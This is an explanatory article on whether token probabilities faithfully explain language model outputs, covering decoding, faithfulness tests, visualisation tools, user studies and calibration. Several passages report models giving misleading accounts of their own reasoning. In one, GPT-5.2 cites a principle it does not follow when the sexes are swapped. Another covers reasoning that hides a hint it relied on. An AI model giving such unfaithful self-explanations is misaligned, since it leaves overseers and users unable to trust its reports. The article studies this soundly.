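# Do token probabilities explain why a language model says what it says?

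## What a token-probability path is and what a faithful explanation must do

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on large models of this kind. To write, the software picks a next piece, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each chosen piece has a probability, and so do the pieces that could have been chosen instead. Many programming interfaces return these probabilities, and various tools colour the words by them or draw them as branching trees. Whether this record explains the output depends on what one wants explained, and on what counts as a correct explanation of a process that nobody can understand just by looking at it, even though reading the record can easily feel like watching a decision take shape.

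### From scores to text

The pieces are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English most tokens roughly match words, often with a space attached. Other languages break into smaller bits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand, and at each step it computes a score, or logit, for every one of them. Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

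$$P(v \mid w_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $w_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution.

Jurafsky and Martin work an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits of *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same constant to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because it cancels in the fraction, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit of *all* is 0.3 higher than that of *the*, so *all* is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as likely. Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithm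 of each probability, called the log-probability or logprob, which for *all* is about −0.81.

The model's output for this step is the whole distribution, and picking one token from it is a separate job called decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, here *all*. It gives the same text every time for the same model and context, but that text tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems sample instead. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. If the dart hits the piece for *the*, then *the* goes into the text, and *all* stays in the record as the more probable alternative. The probabilities explain how likely *the* was, but not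 why it came up this time, because that depended on a random number that carries no information about language.

Most systems also reshape the distribution before the dart flies. Temperature is a number $\tau$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$P_\tau(v \mid w_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, the four probabilities become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02. At $\tau = 0.1$, *all* has probability 0.95 and sampling is nearly greedy, while at $\tau = 10$ the four words are almost equally likely. Truncation removes unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a threshold such as 0.9, and both rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Aboulalaâ motivates truncation with a calculation. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each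 step, the chance of never drawing one over 500 tokens is $0.97^{500}$, less than one in a million. A single odd token can derail the rest of the text because every later prediction depends on it.

*BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, calls the distribution left after these adjustments the *effective distribution*. Anyone reading a token probability has to know whether it comes from the effective distribution or the model's original one. In the toy example, the token *that* has an original probability of 0.08, but its probability is 0.02 at temperature 0.5 and 0 under top-k with *k* = 3.

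### A tree small enough to write out

A whole text has a probability too. By the chain rule it is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The logprobs of the tokens therefore add up to the logprob of the text. Because the text's probability is a product of numbers below one, it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the text made up of those tokens has a probability of about 0.004 after seven steps and about $10^{-35}$ after a hundred. Nearly every long text is very improbable, even a sensible one, so a low probability for the whole text doesn't show that the model was unsure of its answer.

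A token-probability path lists the tokens of an output in order, each with its probability and its likely alternatives. It follows one route through a huge tree of possible texts and shows only the first token of the branches that leave that route. A two-step tree illustrates how much this can hide. The first token is A or B. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, but only two can follow B, one likely and one unlikely.

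| First token | Second token | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | any of ten, at 0.1 each | 0.06 each |
| B (0.4) | the strong one, at 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | the weak one, at 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes A, which has probability 0.6 against B's 0.4, and ends with a text of probability 0.06. The most probable text starts with B and is six times as likely. Choosing the most probable token at each step does not, in general, produce the most probable text. Plain sampling produces B's main text 36% of the time, which matches its probability. Lowering the temperature, which people often do to get the model's "safest" answer, makes that text rarer here. At $\tau = 0.5$ the first-step probabilities become 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, and the text appears only about 30% of the time. Its frequency approaches zero as the temperature does.

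Beam search is designed for this problem. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains the best. If it keeps two, it retains both A and B, then finds the text with probability 0.36 at the next step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the score of a partial text as the sum of its logprobs. Developers often divide this sum by a power of the text's length, because longer texts would otherwise score lower simply for having more tokens. The method suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most likely text is often short, bland or repetitive, and according to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026.

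The 0.6 probability of A is the sum over ten texts, each with probability 0.06. A token can have the same probability whether it leads to one likely continuation or many unlikely ones.

Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_v P(v \mid w_{<t}) \log P(v \mid w_{<t})$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and greatest when every token has an equal share. The first step of the tree has an entropy of 0.97 bits, calculated with base-2 logarithms. Entropy rises to 3.32 bits after A and falls to 0.47 bits after B. A reader who scans for uncertainty will stop at the token after A, but entropy doesn't show whether anything important happens there.

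Most people use language models that have had further training after learning to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained on requests paired with suitable responses, so it answers a question where the original model might have continued with more questions. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and reasoning models have been trained to write long ones, often on mathematics and other problems with checkable solutions. A model generates its reasoning and its answer in the same loop, one token at a time, and each token of the answer depends on the reasoning as well as the question. A path can therefore run through thousands of tokens of reasoning before it reaches the answer to be explained.

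### Convincing and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers had often run together. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output. Later surveys keep the distinction. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, judge explanation methods by these two standards, and Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps a person do something. (The word "faithful" has another use in work on hallucination, where it means staying true to the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers confuse the two.)

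Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output. User performance therefore can't establish faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't establish it either, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

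A token-probability path can record the probabilities accurately and still be a bad account of why the model produced its output. The numbers come straight from the computation that produced the text and weren't made up afterwards, but that doesn't make them a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a method is said to be interpretable by design, researchers should verify that claim like any other. Their example is attention, the weights by which a model draws on different parts of its input. These weights are also real numbers from inside the computation, yet several studies had cast doubt on them as explanations.

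### Testing without seeing the process

Researchers can't observe a model's true process directly, so they can't check the explanation against it and must use indirect tests.

Some tests of faithfulness use interventions, on the principle that if an explanation implies something mattered, changing it should change the output. For highlighted words, Sun describes two standard tests: delete the words and see whether the model's confidence in its original answer drops (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and see whether the answer stays the same (sufficiency). For a written explanation, a tester can insert a word into the input, and if the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. For a chain of thought, the tester edits the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match.

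*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt such tests for language models. The same model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, so a single changed answer may not be due to the edit. Removing a comma can also change the output, which makes it hard to attribute a change to the meaning of the removed text. If an edit makes the input unnatural, the model may refuse to answer or fall back on what it learned in training. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed. Testers can still use intervention, but they need to do many runs and compare the edit with harmless edits of a similar size.

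The other family asks whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure in two phases. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the answer to the changed one. Then the predictor guesses again with the explanation in hand. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

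$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, the models' written explanations of their own answers scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so general good sense about the question does not account for all of the benefit.

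The same method also revealed some failures. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Its explanation was plausible, but a reader who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would stay on course again. Each model answered each question only once, so the concern that answers may vary between runs applies here too, although Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

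It is unclear how widely the positive result applies. Mayne and colleagues used two-way choices on short structured descriptions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. Extra training in explaining themselves led the models to write confident, specific explanations that helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones.

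An explanation might help predict what a model does while getting the causes wrong. Passing a prediction test is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but probably weaker evidence than a well-controlled intervention. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would be strictly faithful everywhere, and proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular task and particular inputs. That seems the right approach for token probabilities, as long as we also specify which question they are meant to answer.

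### Three questions for a path

A tester can derive a prediction from a written explanation, for example that the answer will change if a particular word is removed. A token-probability path is only a list of probabilities, so it gives no such prediction until someone specifies what it is supposed to explain. People want at least three different things from a path, and it can succeed on one and fail on another.

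A token-probability path is most useful for showing what else the model could have said at a given step. It lists the alternatives with their probabilities, which is enough if the reader knows which distribution they come from and how many tokens the interface left out. Anyone can check the probabilities by running the same step many times and counting how often each token appears. But the alternatives only cover the next token. In the small tree, a path through A lists B at 0.4 but doesn't show that the most likely text overall goes through B.

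The probabilities along a path do not show where in the text the answer was settled. If the ten texts starting with A are ten wordings of "yes" and both texts starting with B mean "no", the first token settles the answer, and the high entropy after A reflects a choice between phrasings. If the ten texts name ten different cities, the second token settles it. All twelve texts might also give the same answer in different words, in which case it was fixed before the first token. The path through A has the same probabilities in all three cases. To tell them apart, one has to replace a token, let the model continue many times, and compare the final answers. Researchers who do this call a token a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative sharply changes the outcome.

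A token's probability doesn't show why the model favoured it. In Aboulalaâ's account of the logit, the network compresses the whole context into one long list of numbers, each token in the vocabulary has its own list, and the logit measures how well the two match. A leading phrase in the prompt, a fact from training and a step in the earlier reasoning can all affect the context's list, and their effects have merged by the time the network produces a probability. Two prompts can give token A a probability of 0.6 for entirely different reasons, and the two paths would look alike. To find the reason, a researcher has to change something in the prompt or inside the network and see whether the probability changes.

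## How paths are shown to people and whether the displays help

A thousand-token reply with twenty candidates recorded at each step makes a path of twenty thousand entries. That is too many for people to read, so every tool that displays a path leaves most of it out. The choice of what to leave out limits the questions people can answer with the display. Researchers have tested only a few times whether people do anything better with a display than without one.

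### Coloured text and panels of alternatives

A common display colours each token of the finished text by its logprob. ELI5, a Python library for inspecting machine-learning models, does this with a function named `explain_prediction`. In the library's tutorial, *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, GPT-4o reads a description of a table lamp and returns its materials, type, colour, price and a short summary. The description doesn't mention a price, but the prompt tells the model to estimate one. The colours show a very high probability for "metal", somewhat lower ones for the type and colour, and a much lower one for the price of $150. Two further runs gave $199.99 and $165. Here the colouring usefully picks out the value the model had to guess. The summary's colours are harder to interpret, because there are many good ways to summarise a lamp and a low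 probability may only mean that another word would have done as well.

The tutorial then asks GPT-4o to analyse the likely price before answering. The model writes that $150 to $300 would be reasonable, settles on a midpoint of $225, and puts 225 in the answer with very high probability. The price is just as much a guess as before, but the model now guesses in the analysis and only has to copy the number into the answer. The ELI5 tutorial warns that the final probability is misleading. The colours are accurate in both runs, but in the second, the answer's colour shows how likely the number was once the analysis had been written, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know where the price was settled.

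Colouring whole words takes further processing. The display that *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested on users drops punctuation, averages the logprobs of the tokens in each word, and turns the average back into a probability. Suppose a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The model had about an 8% chance of writing that word, but the averaging gives 43%, so the display shows an uncertainty of 57% instead of 92%. Averaging keeps long words from looking uncertain just because they have more tokens, but the resulting number is not the probability of the word or of anything else.

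A panel of alternatives also shows the other tokens the model gave the highest probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models, as its example of both this list and colouring tokens by probability. The list lets a reader distinguish a token at 0.4 with one alternative at 0.6 from a token at 0.4 with sixty alternatives at 0.01 each, which colour alone can't do. In the first case, the model could easily have produced one particular other token. Neither display shows how the text would have continued after a different token, so the reader has to imagine it.

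### Trees of continuations

Tree displays, including token-tree explorers such as logitloom, follow some of the alternatives further. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) presents a workspace built around the tree that beam search produces. The tree runs from left to right, starting at the prompt, and the width and label of each line show the probability of the next token. The software marks the end of the most probable branch, gives keywords with similar meanings similar colours, tints the lines by the sentiment of the text so far, and draws a dotted line where the text starts to repeat itself.

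Spinner and colleagues argue that a beam search tree represents the search algorithm directly, so it neither neglects information nor introduces a false rationalisation. The claim about rationalisation is fair, as nobody makes the numbers up afterwards. But the claim that the tree neglects no information is too strong, because a beam of width three keeps only three partial texts at each step and drops everything else. One of the linguists who tried the tool complained that where the distribution is flat, the few branches shown are misleading, because others with nearly the same probability are missing. The linguist wanted to see the top 500 or so. Ordinary chatbots also mostly sample their replies, and a beam search tree shows what a search would have found, which may not include the sampled reply.

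Trees do show things that the finished text leaves out. In *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023), an earlier paper on the same tool, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues counted the words from a topic list that appeared on the main branch and on the branches that beam search had discarded. In one long run with the three-billion-parameter model RedPajama, the main branch had 27 such words, the first rank of discarded branches had 41, and the second had 30. These are raw counts, and the first rank includes every branch that splits off from the main one, so it may have more topic words simply because it has more words.

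In a more informative example, they asked an instruction-tuned RedPajama model which red berries grow on small green bushes, and "raspberries" was not among the three most likely continuations. When they added an instruction not to use the word "raspberries", it became the most likely. The tree made this effect easy to see, but producing it took a second prompt, and the second tree alone does not show that the instruction caused the word to appear there.

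### One session with generAItor

To demonstrate the tool, Spinner and colleagues describe a newspaper author who has a sheet of facts and wants a short article on the United States. They chose GPT-2 Base, a model that was already old and weak, because its faults show up in short examples.

The author starts a tree with "The United States of America" and runs a beam search with a width of three. After two rounds, the most probable branch is stuck in a loop, a nation "of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants". The author selects the second-best branch, which continues with immigrants from all over the globe, hides the earlier part of the tree, and runs the search again from the new text. Soon the model writes of "more than 1.5 million people". The author edits that node to give the real population, 331 million, and a figure for GDP, and the model then predicts that America is the largest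 economy in the world.

A side panel groups the article's keywords by subject, and the author checks that it covers a good range. When the model generates "a nation of immigrants" again, the author asks for replacements from the field of politics and picks "democracy". These suggestions come from a separate dictionary of concepts and a second language model, so GPT-2 may never have ranked "democracy" among its likely tokens. Finally, the author retrains GPT-2 on the finished text so that its later predictions will be closer to that text.

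The tree showed the author the alternatives at each step, and the author made good use of them. It did not show why GPT-2 gave a high probability to the figure of 1.5 million people. The tree also became a less clear record of the model as the session went on. After the first edit, every probability depended partly on the author's words, and after the retraining, the old tree described an earlier version of the model.

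Six people with no background in language models then each spent 15 to 25 minutes on the same task with a researcher beside them. Four computational linguists spent somewhat longer looking for biases and failures to handle negation. All ten found the workspace easy to use. The non-experts said the tree helped them spot and discard repetition, but they disliked the amount of manual work, and one felt that the model was working against him. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone caught more errors or understood the model better.

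### What providers return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can in principle read the score of every token. Customers of a commercial interface get much less. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek return logprobs for only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Consistent with this, a user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for exactly 20 from GPT-4.1 nano.

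The cut-off affects any measure that needs the whole distribution. Toney-Wails and Wails put all the missing probability into one extra token called "other", so that the total comes to one, and note that the resulting entropy is likely a little too low. The shortfall depends on what is missing. If the 20 tokens hold 90% of the probability and the rest is spread evenly over a thousand tokens, the shortfall is $0.1 \times \log_2 1000$, or about one bit. If only 1% is missing and is spread the same way, the shortfall is about 0.1 bits. They also point out that the interface gives alternatives only along the text the model wrote. If a model picks the queen of hearts from a deck of cards, the record can show that "King" was a likely first token, but not which suit would have followed it.

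OpenAI seems not to provide token log probabilities (logprobs) for its reasoning models, judging by user posts on the company's developer forum. GPT-5 models return the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," according to the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, active in March 2026. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says this has been true of every OpenAI reasoning model since the first, o1-preview. In January 2026, however, a user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 did return logprobs when its reasoning effort was set to "none", although the list came back empty when the user also required a fixed output format. Models released later in 2026 may behave differently.

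OpenAI's list of models still includes GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with no notice of withdrawal, so the displays described above can still be used. But they run on older models, or on newer ones with reasoning switched off, and an answer written without reasoning differs from the one a user would normally get. Support varies among other providers. Jiri_Podivin asked about Google's Gemini in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* and was told, in an undated reply, that its OpenAI-compatible interface did not support logprobs yet.

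### Finding errors

A display could help people find errors, trust the system to the right degree, or predict how the model would respond to a changed prompt. These benefits are separate, and most user studies have looked at finding errors.

Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three short coding tasks each, with ten minutes per task. Each task came with a completion from Codex, then OpenAI's code model, that contained at least one mistake. One completion had no highlights, another had highlights on every token with a probability below 0.694, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find those tokens, the researchers had earlier asked nine other programmers to fix the completions, six for each task, and they highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. Both methods highlighted about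 the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

With only 30 people, the differences in unit tests passed could be due to chance. The differences between the two kinds of highlighting in time and in how useful people found them are unlikely to be due to chance. Highlighting by token probability did not beat plain text on any of the main measures.

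The reason is fairly clear from the completions. In one task, the code would have passed every test without an extra "0". The edit-based highlights marked only that character, while the probability-based ones marked "class", "if", "else" and "return", all of them correct. In another, Codex had used a keyword that Python doesn't have and had given the function the wrong name, and the probability-based highlights missed both errors. Probabilities tended to be low where a new stretch of code began or where the model was naming a variable. Many options are acceptable in those places, and a programmer who sees a highlight there will look for a bug that doesn't exist.

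The winning method had a large advantage because it used corrections people had already made to the same code. The result shows what good highlights could do, but a working product would need to predict edits to code that nobody has fixed yet. Whether the highlights came from token probabilities or the better method, participants also wanted explanations of them to help work out what was wrong.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) did find that colouring answers by token probability helped people when an AI search tool was wrong. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length, using a tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw a measurement in red if its token had a probability of 50% or less and in green otherwise, and a third group saw only the red. On the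 first two pairs, the tool was right and all the groups did well. On the third, it tended to give a large car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down. On that pair, 26% of the people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those with red and green and 53% of those with red alone.

The colours worked by making people check the answers. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query on the third pair, 2 of 19 in the plain group asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 in the coloured groups. On the second pair, where the answer was right, only 5 of 24 had done so, which suggests that people were responding to the red and hadn't just become generally more suspicious.

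But the researchers made sure the colours were right by giving the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the third pair, so that its correct numbers had high probability and its mistakes had low probability. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a warning that appears in the right place, but not how often token probabilities would put it there. The tool also coloured only measurements, which have one right value and leave little room for rephrasing, and that may be a large part of why the results differed from those of the coding study. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches directly, by colouring only the facts in one version of a text and every token in another.

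### Trusting the system to the right degree

Microsoft uses low-probability highlighting as an example in its design guidance, *Uncertainty highlighting*, and adds that measures against overreliance need testing with real users and can backfire. Villavicencio and colleagues report something like such a backfire.

In one study, 192 people were given eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw every word shaded red according to its token probability, with a slider to hide the fainter shades. The rest saw either one confidence score for the whole answer or a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. The model had stated both kinds of score itself.

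People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no display. Agreement rose for both correct answers (from about 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from about 52% to 57%, though the paper's table gives 47% and 58%). Accuracy was about the same, at 64.8% with the shading and 65.7% without. The researchers suggest that word-level cues work as local reassurance. That seems plausible, since most words in fluent text have high probabilities and a mostly unshaded answer looks sound whether or not it is true. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them visual noise.

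The increase in agreement was barely statistically significant, and the study measured many outcomes, so the size of the increase may not replicate. The lack of any gain in accuracy is consistent with older work. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions. People can expect three in ten answers scored at 70% to be wrong, but they can't tell from the score which ones are wrong.

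People may need more help with what to do after they notice a highlight. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and Zhuang (2026) compared ordinary confidence cues with a system that gathers the uncertain parts of a text into a ranked list, with background and possible responses for each. The 18 participants tried both, and with the list they checked the text more efficiently and reported less effort. The study is small, and it is better evidence about how to organise warnings than about where they should come from.

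### Predicting what the model would do

None of these studies asked participants to predict anything about the model, although better prediction on changed inputs is the only one of the three benefits that would count as evidence of faithfulness. There seems to be no published test in which people, or other models, saw a token-probability path and then predicted how the model would answer a changed prompt.

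Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations this way and found that they raised the predictors' raw accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The predictors were five language models, so the result may not carry over to human readers. To keep the changed questions realistic, the researchers took them from real datasets and allowed at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, to differ from the original. The result also held when the predictors saw the model's reasoning text instead of the explanation written for the user.

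In the same test, Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On questions about people's income, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the person's education had changed as when it had not. Changes in sex, race or age made no difference.

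The same procedure would work for token probabilities, with the path in place of the explanation. Seeing the path should improve predictions somewhat. If a model says "yes, heart disease" with a probability of 0.55 for one patient and 0.98 for another, it is reasonable to expect that a small change will flip the first answer more easily than the second. But the path doesn't show whether changing the patient's age or the type of chest pain would flip it, whereas a written explanation at least includes a claim about that. A good test would therefore score separately whether the predictor can tell which answers are fragile and whether it can tell which changes would flip them. With a model that reasons before it answers, the predictor might fail even at the first task, because the final "yes" could have a probability close to one for both patients, as with the price of the lamp.

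## What the probabilities can and cannot mean in theory

There is a good argument for treating the path as an explanation. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write each step of generation as two functions:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$$

The network $f_D$ turns the text so far, $S_{i-1}$, into a next-token distribution $D_i$. The sampler $f_T$ turns that distribution and random noise, $U_i$, into a token $T_i$. Whatever the network has computed about the question or the user can affect this token only through $D_i$, so someone who knows the whole distribution could not predict the token any better by also studying the inside of the network.

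The effective distribution shows exactly how likely each token was. A model's written explanation of its answer is not guaranteed to be as faithful, because the model generates that text from new distributions, and nothing in the procedure makes it describe how the answer was produced.

But the guarantee covers only the step from the distribution to the token. People who ask why a model said something usually want to know how the model got from the text to the distribution.

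### One distribution, several possible causes

Suppose a prompt contains a medical question with two options, A and B, evidence from test results that favours B, and a hint that a professor thinks the answer is B. Without the evidence or the hint, a model would give each option a probability of 0.5. Model E uses only the evidence, and Model H uses only the hint. In both models, this raises B's logit by 2.2 relative to A's, which gives B a probability of 0.9. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the probabilities are the same whether the evidence or the hint produced that difference.

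If someone removes the remark, Model E still gives B a probability of 0.9, but Model H's probability for B drops to 0.5. Two other models show why a single change to the prompt may not be enough.

| What the model relies on | Results and remark | Results only | Remark only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results (Model E) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Remark (Model H) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
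| Whichever is present | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A tester who only removes the remark can't distinguish Model E from the model in the last row, and might conclude that the remark influences neither. But in the last row, the remark would have been enough by itself. Even the full table shows only which parts of the prompt mattered, not how the network used them.

The same problem can affect a whole path. Both models could write the same chain of thought about the test results, assign the same probability to every token, and never mention the professor. Researchers have planted hints in the prompts of real models to measure how often something like this happens.

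### Wordings and meanings

The distribution is over tokens, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of one exact string. Readers usually care about what the string means. Suppose a model has four possible replies, "yes", "correct", "it is" and "no", at 0.25 each. The entropy over wordings is 2 bits, the most that four options can have. Three of the replies mean yes, so the meanings have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and an entropy of about 0.81 bits. The difference is the uncertainty about how to say yes:

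$$H(\text{wording}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning}) = 0.81 + 0.75 \times \log_2 3 = 2$$

More than half of the measured uncertainty here is about phrasing.

When an answer's probability is split among several wordings, a less likely answer can also look like the most likely one. If three ways of saying yes have probability 0.2 each and "no" has 0.4, yes is more likely overall, at 0.6, but greedy decoding picks "no" and a panel of alternatives lists it first. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface form competition in 2021. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) illustrates it with a model that gives some of the probability for "heads" to "the coin landed on heads".

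In the yes-or-no example, a reader could add up the probabilities by hand, because each reply starts with a different token. Longer answers make that impossible. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". A path that follows one of these shows at most the first token of the others. The probability of a meaning $m$ is a sum over every string that expresses it:

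$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{w \,:\, \phi(w) = m} P(w \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\phi$ is a rule that assigns each string a meaning. Nobody can list all the strings, so researchers sample several answers and group them by meaning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called semantic entropy. A judge, often another language model, takes the answers in order and puts each one in the first group whose first member means the same, or starts a new group if there is no match. The entropy is calculated from each group's share of the sample. The result depends on the judge. Wagner and Abend ask where a judge should put "probably heads", which doesn't mean the same as "heads" but doesn't name a different outcome either.

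Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tries to estimate the probabilities of states of the world, such as whether a patient is an urgent case, from the probabilities of phrases. In an invented example, one prompt gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the two phrases both mean that the case is urgent, and their probabilities add up to 0.60 each time. To estimate the probability that the patient is urgent, Dixon corrects this total with a formula fitted to cases where the right probabilities are available. In the example, the formula might turn 0.60 into 0.51.

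The correction made a large difference when Dixon tested it with two small GPT models on 520 artificial scenarios that had exact probabilities for three states. The entropy of the models' uncorrected replies had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty (−0.001), while the corrected version had a correlation of 0.74. The models could only reply with one of three codes, so competition between wordings can hardly explain the mismatch. In a smaller test, ordinary rewording usually had little effect on the estimates. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states added no information, but it moved the estimates beyond the allowed margin in 29% of cases for one model and 19% for the other.

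A low probability doesn't mean that a model treats a statement as false. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a small model given "A computer is not an" assigns "airplane" a probability of 0.0055, although the completed sentence is true, as it would be with many other words. The entropy of the likely continuations corresponds to about 53 equally likely words, so a suitable word would get only about 2% on average. After "A computer is an", the probability of "airplane" falls to 0.00003. The contrast between the two prompts is informative, but 0.0055 alone is not. Richardson and colleagues therefore rescale each probability according to how many plausible continuations compete with it before treating it as a judgement of whether the word fits.

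### What training aims at

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wagner and Abend argue that when a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.9, it is unsound to read this as an estimate that the coin has a 90% chance of landing heads. Their reason is that the stages of training train the model toward different distributions.

Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in a large body of text. Even an ideal pretrained model reproduces how often people write things, which may differ from how often those things happen. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Supervised instruction tuning then shifts the model towards the frequencies in a collection of helpful responses. Reward-based training then scores individual answers. A model gets the highest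 expected score by always giving the best answer, and only a penalty for straying from the earlier model stops it from putting all its probability on that answer.

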